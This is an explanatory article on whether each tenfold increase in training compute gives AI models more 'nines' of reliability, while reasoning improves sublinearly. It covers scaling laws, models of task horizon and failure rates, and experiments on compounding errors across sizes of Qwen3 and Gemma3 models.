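# What Each Tenfold Increase in Training Compute Buys: Diminishing Returns, Reliability and Reasoning in AI Models

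## The claim and what it takes to test it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have raised it steeply from one generation to the next, and costs have risen steeply too. Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models at the time, said in March 2024 that each further order of magnitude, or factor of ten, "gives more nines of reliability at things" and so "unlocks things like agents", but reasoning seemed to him to improve not linearly "but rather somewhat sublinearly". He said this about an hour into *How LLMs actually think*, an episode of Dwarkesh Podcast in which the host, Dwarkesh Patel, talked with him and Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Patel released the episode on 28 March 2024, according to its listing, Metacast's *How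 to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind* (2024).

The three were discussing how many more tenfold increases anyone could afford. Patel argued that each GPT generation takes about a hundred times the compute of the last, so by around GPT-7 a single model would consume a significant fraction of the economy. If models of that size could not yet speed up AI research, progress would stall. Bricken traced this argument to the researcher Carl Shulman. Douglas generally agreed, and spoke of "almost diminishing returns on capability" before drawing his contrast between reliability and reasoning.

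Patel called this "a very bearish sign". A friend had told him that GPT-4 did not obviously enable many applications that GPT-3.5 could not already support. If gains were shrinking while their cost grew exponentially, GPT-5 might disappoint too. Douglas answered that the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been huge and that another of the same size would be extraordinary. He expected the next generation to be "very smart plus lots of reliability", though not a genius. Not wanting to sound pessimistic, he later added that if GPT-4 cost something like $100 million, private companies could plausibly pay for runs of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and a national consortium perhaps for one of $1 trillion. That would be four more tenfold increases in spending, and he thought even smaller jumps along the way would yield very reliable agents.

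Douglas had already said something similar near the start of the interview. Patel had supposed that AI agents had not taken off because models could not stay with a task for hours or weeks, but Douglas blamed reliability. He said a model will not look like an agent unless it can complete one task after another with high enough probability. He thought GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra fell short, but that the next step in model scale might add "that extra nine", even though the loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, would barely fall. Patel objected that unreliability over a chain of tasks is the same problem as difficulty with long tasks. Douglas agreed, because errors compound, and added that nobody had properly studied success rates over long tasks. In a second Dwarkesh Podcast interview, in 2025, Patel asked him whether he would still describe the obstacle in terms of nines.

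### The terms

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word). When it predicts wrongly, the training procedure supplies the right token and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Loss measures how far off the predictions are, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the second stage, the model attempts tasks and the procedure rewards successful attempts. Douglas described the ideal case as one very sparse signal, such as whether a client liked a set of blueprints. As Bricken pointed out, a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, so it needs some reliability before RL can add more.

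Training compute covers both stages unless a source defines it more narrowly, and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, and one order of magnitude more would be 6 × 10²⁴. When Douglas spoke of "model scale" in early 2024, he mostly meant pretraining. Developers have since shifted a good deal of effort to RL.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets people compare models. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, editing them and running the result, without a person directing every step. Most benchmarks of the time consisted of single self-contained problems, and Douglas thought people could learn little about agents from them. He made a partial exception for SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs for models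 to fix, though even those tasks took less than an hour.

"Nines" is engineers' shorthand for counting how rarely something fails. Formally, the number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate.

| Success rate | Failure rate | Nines | Failures in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 1 |

The number of nines can be fractional. A 50% success rate is 0.3 nines, and 80% is 0.7. Each added nine divides failures by ten, whatever the starting rate. A model that goes from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% gains one nine each time, but it gains nine percentage points at the first step and only 0.9 at the second. The same results therefore show sharply diminishing returns when plotted as percentages and a straight line when plotted as nines.

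### Four claims in one

The statement breaks down into four claims, on which different evidence bears:

1. Each order of magnitude of training compute adds less capability than the one before.
2. Gains in reliability do not shrink in this way.
3. Gains in reasoning are sublinear.
4. Reliability is what agents lacked.

Douglas said that each order of magnitude brings more nines of reliability, but he didn't say how many. Gains of one nine, then half of one, then a quarter would still fit his words. However, his contrast with reasoning has little point unless reliability holds up better, and reading him to mean that gains hold steady makes the claim one that evidence could contradict. He was also reporting an impression. He introduced the remark about nines with "It feels to me" and limited the one about reasoning to "at least at the moment".

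Reliability and reasoning are harder to keep apart than the list suggests. Reasoning here means working out the answer to an unfamiliar problem that takes several dependent steps. A model can fail at such a problem because it never finds a method that works, or because it finds one but makes a mistake in a single step. The second kind of failure is one of execution, and it looks much more like unreliability than bad reasoning. A low score on a mathematics test is not enough to distinguish the two.

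The claim about agents is different because it is about what causes them to disappoint. Reliability could rise by a full nine with every tenfold increase in compute, and agents could still disappoint for some other reason. Bricken suggested one possible reason in the same conversation when he said that a model would need not only a few more nines to be really useful in his own work, but also very long and cheap context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Douglas did not think context had been the limiting factor up to then.

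### Two meanings of "linear"

The meaning of "sublinear" depends on what "linear" means. It can mean that performance rises by a fixed amount for every unit of compute (*P* = *a* + *bC*, where *P* is performance and *C* is compute), or for every tenfold increase in compute (*P* = *a* + *b* log₁₀*C*), which is called "linear in log compute". The two are very different, as some invented scores on a 100-point test show.

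| Compute | Linear per unit | Linear per tenfold | Sublinear per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 7 | 60 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 70 | 59 |

A model that gains ten points with every tenfold increase in compute improves linearly per tenfold but sublinearly per unit of compute, since each ten points takes ten times as much compute as the last ten. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, is largely about how easily readers miss this. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it plotted scores on a mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic axis, and the points rose in a seemingly healthy straight line. A straight line on such an axis means that compute has to grow exponentially for scores to keep rising at a constant rate.

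If Douglas meant linearity per unit of compute, his remark about reasoning is close to trivial, because even steady gains per tenfold increase in compute would count as sublinear. The remark also wouldn't distinguish reasoning from much else. If he meant linearity per tenfold increase, the remark could turn out to be false. This reading fits his wording, since the sentence just before is about what "each incremental order of magnitude" brings. Patel's reply mixed the two readings, describing capability gains that diminish and costs that rise exponentially.

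Even when gains are measured per tenfold increase in compute, a curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to reasoning. No model can score above 100%, so a plot of benchmark scores against log compute must eventually level off. Forethought describes the usual result as an S-curve that looks roughly straight between about 20% and 80%. Its examples concern compute spent while a model answers, but the same ceiling applies to training compute. Shrinking gains near the top of a test may only mean that the test has no harder questions left.

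### Why the test is hard

Testing the claim directly means comparing models' reliability and reasoning with the compute used to train them, but outsiders lack the compute figures for the strongest models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their flagship models. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute of the final training run. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on every compute question, and disclosure was poorest for the models that outsiders believe used the most compute. AI21 Labs disclosed its figure in 2024 but not in 2025.

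Open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, only partly make up for this. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the same index's pretraining criteria to 41 such releases and found that two met the criterion for final training compute. That criterion is strict, and some developers who failed it had published processor-hours or a compute budget, but without enough detail. Researchers therefore work with estimates of uneven quality. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) is a statistical study of released models. Its researchers knew of only one source for the parameter and training-token counts of large proprietary models, the website lifearchitect.ai, and its figures are also estimates.

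Compute figures and reliability figures also tend to exist for different models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled public records on 62 systems. All 35 open models had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. He found time horizons, the research organisation METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, only for closed systems. Seven systems had both numbers, which is very few points to fit a curve to. Costa chose his sample and does not present it as a census, and the paper is a single-author preprint.

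Even a complete list would not isolate compute, because training methods improve at the same time. Researchers account for this with effective compute, the raw compute that would be needed to match a model's performance if methods had not changed. In January 2025 Forethought cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such trends, that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, with substantial uncertainty. At that rate, a model trained two years after its predecessor on ten times the raw compute has about ninety times the effective compute. Crediting the whole improvement to the tenfold increase in raw compute would overstate the effect of that increase. Costa raises the same problem with his seven systems, since a line fitted through them cannot separate the effect of compute from the effects of algorithms, data, effort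 at answering time or the way the tests were run. Experimenters can separate these by training a family of models that differ in size and little else, such as the Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order, but the public record of frontier releases has nothing comparable.

The compute a model uses while answering has become a serious confounder since Douglas spoke. By Forethought's reading of the published chart for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, the low-compute version of OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much compute per task as the low-compute version of o1, and the high-compute version of o3 used more than a thousand times as much. A higher score for o3 therefore partly reflects how long it ran. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* excluded ten reasoning models, which work at length before they answer, because its data did not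 capture this compute.

The results also depend on what is measured. "Reliability" can mean the share of tasks a model completes, the length of task it completes at a fixed success rate, or whether it gets the same result when it repeats a task, and a model may improve on one of these but not another. "Reasoning" usually means a score on mathematics, science or logic problems, but faulty questions or a change of phrasing can shift the score even if the model's ability stays the same. The scoring rule can also hide progress. Bricken cited work led by Rylan Schaeffer on tasks that count as solved only if the model gets every one of several tokens right. On such tasks, a model can improve for a long time with little change in its score, then appear to gain a new ability suddenly. Patel gave the example of a model that solves a coding problem once in a thousand tries, then once in a hundred,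 then once in ten. This progress looks steady on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale it is barely visible until late.

Costa ran into the same difficulty when he compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. He fitted a line from the MMLU scores to the MMLU-Pro scores, where a slope of one would mean that both tests spread the models out equally. The slope was 1.31 in plain percentages, 1.98 on a logarithmic scale, and 0.98 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones).

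## From compute to errors to task length: the arithmetic

Researchers know much more precisely how compute changes a model's loss than how it changes the model's success at tasks. A simple formula relates a model's error rate on single steps to the length of task it can finish, but no comparable formula relates loss to error rate. Much of the argument over diminishing returns comes from treating loss and error rate as the same quantity.

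### How loss falls with compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the loss laws that later work built on. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model had the best mix of size and data for its compute, its loss followed a power law:

*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)⁰·⁰⁵

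Here *C* is compute and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Starting from a loss of 3.00, three tenfold increases reduce it to 2.67, 2.38 and then 2.12. Because each cut is 11% of a smaller loss, the absolute gain shrinks from 0.33 to 0.29 and then 0.26.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening but warned that it would have to flatten before loss reached zero. Written language is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "I had lunch with" can continue in thousands of ways, and no amount of compute removes the uncertainty about which one the writer chose.

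Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave that unpredictability a term of its own. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they trained more than 400 models and described the loss by

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The formula is usually known as the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test their findings. Chinchilla used the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and learned from four times as many tokens, and it did better. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, whereas Hoffmann's found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Compute alone therefore doesn't fix the loss. The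 laws describe what it buys for a developer who spends it well.

The constants that Hoffmann's team published fit their own data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the law for Epoch AI. They traced the poor fit to rounding and to an optimisation program that had stopped too early, and the Hoffmann team confirmed the early stopping. Printing one exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The refit, unlike the original, agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla. It gives *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *α* = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and *β* = 0.3658.

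Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. With that approximation and the best split between model size and data, the refitted law implies the following losses.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 1.82 | 0.21 | 2.03 | |
| 10²⁴ | 1.82 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.82 | 0.09 | 1.91 | 0.05 |
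| 10²⁶ | 1.82 | 0.06 | 1.88 | 0.03 |

The reducible part shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in training compute, even as the total appears to level off.

The second decimal place of these losses is not very reliable. Every row is an extrapolation, because even the largest model in the original experiments, trained on the largest dataset, would have used only about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The refit's standard error for *E* is 0.03, which is half of the reducible loss left in the last row. Hoffmann's unrounded constants give 1.99, 1.90, 1.84 and 1.79 for the same four budgets, with an irreducible loss of 1.69. The advice on dividing compute between model size and data is more reliable, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis in several ways.

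### Whether a small exponent is bad news

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used Kaplan's exponent to calculate how much compute a given reduction in loss requires. An exponent of 0.05 is one twentieth, so halving the loss means doubling the compute twenty times, or multiplying it by about a million. The published chart matches this, with loss falling from 6 to 3 as compute rises by six orders of magnitude. If accuracy is defined as one divided by loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem that scales this way tractable. The Chinchilla curve requires even more compute than a power law would. Ord thinks better algorithms don't solve the problem, because they divide the compute required by a constant without changing the shape of the curve.

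Models trained this way still impressed nearly everyone. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and each was plainly better. He argues that progress per year can be fast even when progress per unit of compute is poor, as long as developers can afford to raise spending steeply. He also allows that practical benefits may grow much faster than technical measures of quality.

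That last concession matters because the reciprocal of loss is only one possible measure of accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty. When loss falls from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from about 400 to 20. The same millionfold increase in compute therefore doubles accuracy on Ord's scale but cuts perplexity by a factor of twenty, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either measure.

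In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model how diminishing returns affect the gap between two developers who start with $1,000 each and train on the same kind of text. One raises its spending about 3.6-fold every year, while the other, the "meek" one, keeps its spending constant. For both, hardware becomes 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and algorithms 2.8 times as efficient. Loss follows a version of the Chinchilla law, 1.7 + 1070*C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵. The big spender pulls ahead at first, but the reducible loss of both models keeps shrinking towards zero, so the gap between them must eventually close. With these growth rates, their formula gives the widest gap a little over three years after the start, or after about ten years if the exponent is close to Kaplan's. They conclude that even a developer whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone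 else's will end up with little advantage in capability.

The conclusion depends on loss being a fair measure of capability, and they offer several reasons to think it is. Scores on MMLU rise along an S-curve as estimated loss falls. It also takes more text to tell two models apart as their losses converge. By their formula, the average number of tokens an ideal observer needs, accepting a 5% risk of error, is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. For the losses in the table above, that is about 37 tokens to tell the 10²³ model from the 10²⁴ one, and about 83, still only a short paragraph, to tell the 10²⁵ model from the 10²⁶ one.

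But loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any task that someone would pay for. Suppose that predicting one token in 10,000 requires arithmetic, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to zero. The model has learned to calculate, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0005, far less than any step in the table. Gundlach and colleagues concede this point, also using the example of elementary arithmetic. They also concede that a tiny edge can decide a contest between rivals, and that reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, so that closeness to human text is no longer the aim. Their result is sound and supports the view that each tenfold increase in compute adds less, but only for next-token prediction on a fixed body of text.

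### Nines per tenfold

Reliability depends on how fast the failure rate on a task falls, and that has an exponent of its own. If the failure rate *ε* is a power law in compute,

*ε* = *kC*⁻ᵃ

then the number of nines, which is −log₁₀*ε*, is

nines = −log₁₀*k* + *a* log₁₀*C*

Each tenfold increase in compute raises log₁₀*C* by one and so adds the same number of nines, *a*.

| Exponent *a* | Failures after a tenfold increase in compute | Nines gained | Tenfold increases needed for one nine |
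|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 89% of before | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 45% of before | 0.35 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 32% of before | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10% of before | 1 | 1 |

A power law is therefore enough to produce steady gains in nines. A full nine for every tenfold increase in compute is a much stronger claim, because it requires *a* = 1, which means failures must fall by the same factor as compute rises. Douglas hoped for an "extra nine" from the next step in model scale. If a step means the hundredfold increase in compute between GPT generations, that would need an exponent of only 0.5.

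Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 is the wrong value for *a* because it describes the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Using it would imply that a single nine takes twenty tenfold increases in compute, which nobody could ever afford. In Epoch AI's refit, the reducible part alone falls with an exponent of about 0.18, more than three times as large. Even that exponent doesn't directly measure failures, which could fall much faster or more slowly than loss. Suppose a model always picks the most likely token. If its probability for the right token rises from 60% to 90%, its loss on that token drops from 0.51 to 0.11, but it was already choosing correctly. If the probability rises from 49% to 51% and there is only one rival token, the loss barely changes, but a failure becomes a success.

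Theory does not supply the missing link either. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why a language model's loss follows a power law, and explanations developed for other measures of error are hard to apply to this loss.

Gundlach and colleagues do quote one law for errors at an actual task, although the task is classifying images:

error rate = 0.09 + 0.26/(*C* + 0.01)⁰·³⁵

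Without the 0.09, an exponent of 0.35 would add a nine for about every three tenfold increases. With it, the error rate at *C* = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, in the formula's own units, is 35%, 21%, 14% and 11%. These rates equal 0.46, 0.69, 0.85 and 0.95 nines, so the gain per tenfold increase falls from 0.23 to 0.10, and no amount of compute takes the total past 1.05. A floor like this may come from mislabelled or ambiguous pictures rather than from the models. Either way, it prevents a steady rise in nines, which requires the error rate to keep shrinking towards zero.

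### From single steps to long tasks

An agent has to get many steps right, so small differences in per-step accuracy become large differences in what it can finish. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, define horizon length as the number of steps at which a model's chance of having made no mistake drops below some chosen level *s*. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and any error ruins the task, the chance of *H* correct steps in a row is *p*ᴴ. Setting this equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives

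*H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*)

At *s* = 50%, per-step accuracies of 90%, 99% and 99.9% give horizons of about 7, 69 and 693 steps. When errors are rare, ln(*p*) is close to minus the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times as long. The required success rate matters just as much. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right can take 693 steps with an even chance of success, but only about ten if the whole task must succeed 99% of the time.

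Sinha and colleagues also use the formula to calculate the per-step accuracy needed for a given horizon. For the 50% horizon to keep doubling from one step to 32, per-step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. On a test made of single steps, the model would seem to be running out of room to improve, which is the illusion their title refers to.

Returns to compute can still diminish under this formula. If the error rate per step falls as *C*⁻ᵃ, the horizon grows as *C*ᵃ. Doubling the horizon then takes twice the compute when *a* is 1, four times when *a* is 0.5, about seven times when *a* is 0.35, and about a million times when *a* is 0.05. Sinha and colleagues prove that task length can grow exponentially over time even as gains in per-step accuracy shrink, but their proof does not cover how much compute that growth requires.

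Whether returns are better or worse than linear depends on whether they are measured per tenfold increase in compute or per unit of compute. With *a* = 0.3, each tenfold increase roughly halves errors, so the horizon grows from 10 steps to 20, 40 and 80. Each increase adds more steps than the one before, which makes returns per tenfold increase better than linear. But compute has risen a thousandfold while the horizon has risen eightfold, so returns per unit of compute are far worse than linear. For any exponent between zero and one, returns are better than linear per tenfold increase and worse than linear per unit of compute.

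### The half-life model

Real tasks are rarely divided into numbered steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and assumes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of that time. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length. Each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

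On this model, the horizons at success rates *p* and *q* stand in the ratio ln(*p*)/ln(*q*). For an agent with a half-life of one hour, that gives:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 minutes |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

An agent that completes hour-long tasks half the time is thus 99% reliable (two nines) only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord combined these ratios with METR's early finding that 50% horizons doubled every seven months, and calculated that each further nine at a given task length takes about two more years. This estimate measures progress over time, so it includes the effects of better methods as well as more compute.

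Ord proposed the model for two reasons. It fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter, and it offered a possible explanation for why agents fail, which is that longer tasks contain more subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. He presented the second reason only as indirect evidence, and did not claim that the failure rate is exactly constant.

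### Unequal steps, linked errors and recovery

Both formulas treat steps as interchangeable. If a task has 99 routine steps that the model gets right 99.99% of the time and one hard step that it gets right 80% of the time, the model completes the whole task 79.2% of the time. Adding a nine to every routine step, for 99.999% reliability, raises that only to 79.9%. The model needs to get better at the hard step, where it has to work something out, and more reliability elsewhere barely helps. A weak step like this is the simplest way Douglas could be right about nines and still wrong about what agents lack.

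The formulas also assume that errors are independent, so multiplying average accuracies underestimates success when errors cluster in particular tasks. A model might make no mistakes on 99 tasks out of 100 but misunderstand the other and get every step wrong. Its average per-step accuracy is 99%, so the formula predicts 37% success on a 100-step task, but the model's actual success rate is 99% at any length.

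Errors can also become more likely as a task goes on, which makes the formula too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues assume constant accuracy only for the derivation. In their experiments, accuracy declined over the task, partly because the models could see their own earlier mistakes. This effect cannot make a model's first mistake come sooner, since there are no earlier ones to see, but it does make it harder to recover afterwards.

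Agents can also correct their mistakes. An agent with an error rate of 1% per step that notices and repairs nine errors out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%. Its 50% horizon is then 693 steps instead of 69, as if it had gained a nine of reliability, although it makes mistakes as often as before. A developer could get that gain from a larger model, from training in self-correction or simply from a program that runs tests after each step, and an observer who sees only the longer horizon cannot tell which.

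Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This is a standard tool of survival analysis in which the chance of finishing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ). If *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure appears to fall as the task proceeds. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower overall failure rate, but *k* showed no clear relation to model size. Hamilton cautioned that the data were thin, but the pattern was consistent enough to persuade Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that failure rates decline.

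The number of nines gained from a longer horizon depends on *k*. For tasks much shorter than *λ*, the failure rate is approximately (*t*/*λ*)ᵏ, so making all of an agent's horizons ten times as long adds *k* nines at any fixed task length. That is one nine under the half-life model, where *k* is 1, and 0.6 if *k* is 0.6. Lowering *k* from 1 to 0.6 also shrinks the 99% horizon from about 1/70 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,200. But Hamilton's curve fits no better than METR's S-curve, which gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long, and Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that even its standard results have become more sensitive to analytical choices as models approach the limits of its tasks.

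Another, more mundane explanation for a declining failure rate, which Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper, is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent's half-life is 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. It will complete 56% of the 20-minute tasks. If the failure rate were the same for all tasks, it would complete 31% of the 40-minute tasks (56% squared). It actually completes 41%, because most of its successes come from the easier group. The failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it stays constant throughout each task.

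*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates at different task lengths are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Many of these curves could come entirely from tasks with constant failure rates, or even from tasks on which the failure rate rises. Running each task twice can help. In the example above, the agent succeeds on both runs of a 20-minute task 41% of the time, which is also its success rate on a single run of a 40-minute task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, success on two runs always matches success on one run at double the length. If the failure rate rises within a task, success on two runs matches success on one run at less than double the length.

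Applying this test to METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's first release, the test rejected a constant or falling rate, but in the second release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. A rising rate might also only mean that the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time people need to complete them. The work is an unreviewed, single-author preprint and rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. Even so, the proof weakens the inference that a declining curve means agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. That inference was one of the few hints about how reliability behaves beyond the tested range.

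### One improvement in several units

Much of the disagreement over whether returns are diminishing disappears once everyone measures them in the same unit. The table shows a model whose per-step reliability rises by one nine at a time, for example from 99% to 99.9%.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in percentage points | Log-odds (base 10) | 50% horizon (steps) | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
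| 90% | | 0.95 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 9 | 2.00 | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 3.00 | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 4.00 | 6,931 | 99% |

Log-odds rise at an even pace, much like the number of nines, while task length grows faster and faster. Success on the 100-step task jumps from almost zero to more than a third, climbs to 90%, then levels off.

Schaeffer described that leap in 2023 work on all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer has five tokens and counts only when all five are right, a model that gets half its tokens right scores 3%. At 80% per token it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Accuracy per token improves only at an ordinary pace over the same range.

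Gundlach and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks that require several correct MMLU answers in a row. The more answers a task requires, the longer the richer developer keeps its advantage over the meek one. Their curve for five answers cannot rise above 33%. This limit is specific to their fit to MMLU, where no model in their data scored above 80% on a single answer, and 0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33.

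All-or-nothing scoring can produce sudden jumps, but it may not explain all of them. A model might acquire a method it lacked before, in which case its accuracy per token would also jump. Gundlach and colleagues expect most capabilities to improve smoothly as loss falls, but they think some are better described as abrupt.

Nines are a natural unit for tasks that a model can already do, but they understate progress on problems that it mostly fails, which are the subject of much of the research on reasoning. A model that goes from solving 1% of a set of hard problems to solving 10% has become ten times as successful but has gained only 0.04 nines. In base-10 log-odds it has gained about 1.04, the same as in going from 90% to 99%.

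### What this leaves of the contrast

Different units alone could produce Douglas's contrast. If a model's failure rate halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a success rate of 90% on a routine task rises to 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%. An engineer who counts nines sees a steady gain of 0.3 nines each time. If failures on a reasoning test halve in the same way, a score of 40% rises to 70%, 85% and 92.5%, and a researcher who counts percentage points sees gains of 30, 15 and 7.5. They would report that reliability improves steadily and reasoning sublinearly, although both follow the same law. Engineers do tend to describe reliability in nines, and test scores are nearly always given as percentages. To support the contrast, a study has to measure both in the same unit and still find a difference.

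Shrinking gains in loss are not evidence against steady gains in reliability, though those gains alone do not make extra compute worth its price. For each tenfold increase in compute to add a full nine of reliability, the exponent relating failure rate to compute must be 1, and the failure rate must have no floor. Arithmetic cannot determine the exponent for a real task, or whether it is the same for routine steps and unfamiliar problems. To find out, researchers need to compare models that differ in little besides compute, and to run many trials because some failures are rare. Hamilton estimates that telling rival curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

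## Experiments on whether bigger models make fewer mistakes

Developers often release a language model in several sizes, with the same design and much the same training. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 are two such families. A larger model takes more compute to train on the same text, so comparing models within a family is the closest outsiders can get to an experiment on compute. Each model's name includes its number of parameters, so Qwen3 32B has 32 billion.

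### A task with nothing to work out

Besides deriving the horizon-length formula, Sinha and colleagues ran experiments on real models to test execution alone. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives one of the words and must look up the number, add it to a running total and give the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the model needs, and the words arrive in order, so it has nothing to plan. Each model went through 100 of these sequences and had to answer without writing out any working.

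The team compared Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B and Gemma3 models from 4B to 27B. Even small models could be almost perfect on the first step, but the share of runs without a mistake then fell fast, dropping below 50% within 15 turns for the best model. Larger models went significantly more turns without a mistake, although a test of single steps would have shown little difference between them.

The first step is the easiest because the total starts at zero, so the right answer is the number in the dictionary. Every later step also requires a sum. When the team tested the operations separately, models were close to perfect over long runs at looking up numbers and at adding two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add each new number to a running total, and much faster when they had to do the lookup too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a preprint from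 October 2026, describes an easier version of the task, in which models only had to add one to a counter at each step, write it down and read it back. The counter stayed accurate where the running sum had failed, though inserted blocks of text disrupted it. Larger models can't improve on a step that small ones already get right, so how much size helps depends on the step.

Larger models may also score better partly because they format their answers correctly more often. Sinha and colleagues counted an answer in the wrong format as an error. Such errors occurred in about a tenth of samples, more often with smaller models. Qwen3 8B had a higher rate because it often wrote out the whole sum instead of just the result. The team concluded that formatting was not the main cause of failure, and the pattern across sizes stayed the same when the models answered without random sampling.

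### What happens after a mistake

A run counted as failed at its first mistake, but the team also checked whether each later update was correct in itself, regardless of earlier mistakes. This accuracy fell as the run went on, perhaps because models handle long texts less well than short ones, or because earlier mistakes make new ones more likely.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues filled in the earlier turns themselves, made a chosen share of the answers wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They kept the length of the text the same and changed only the number of errors. Accuracy was lower when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in keeping with what came before, so after a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation.

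Larger models were not immune. Size postponed the first mistake but did not stop mistakes from breeding more of them.

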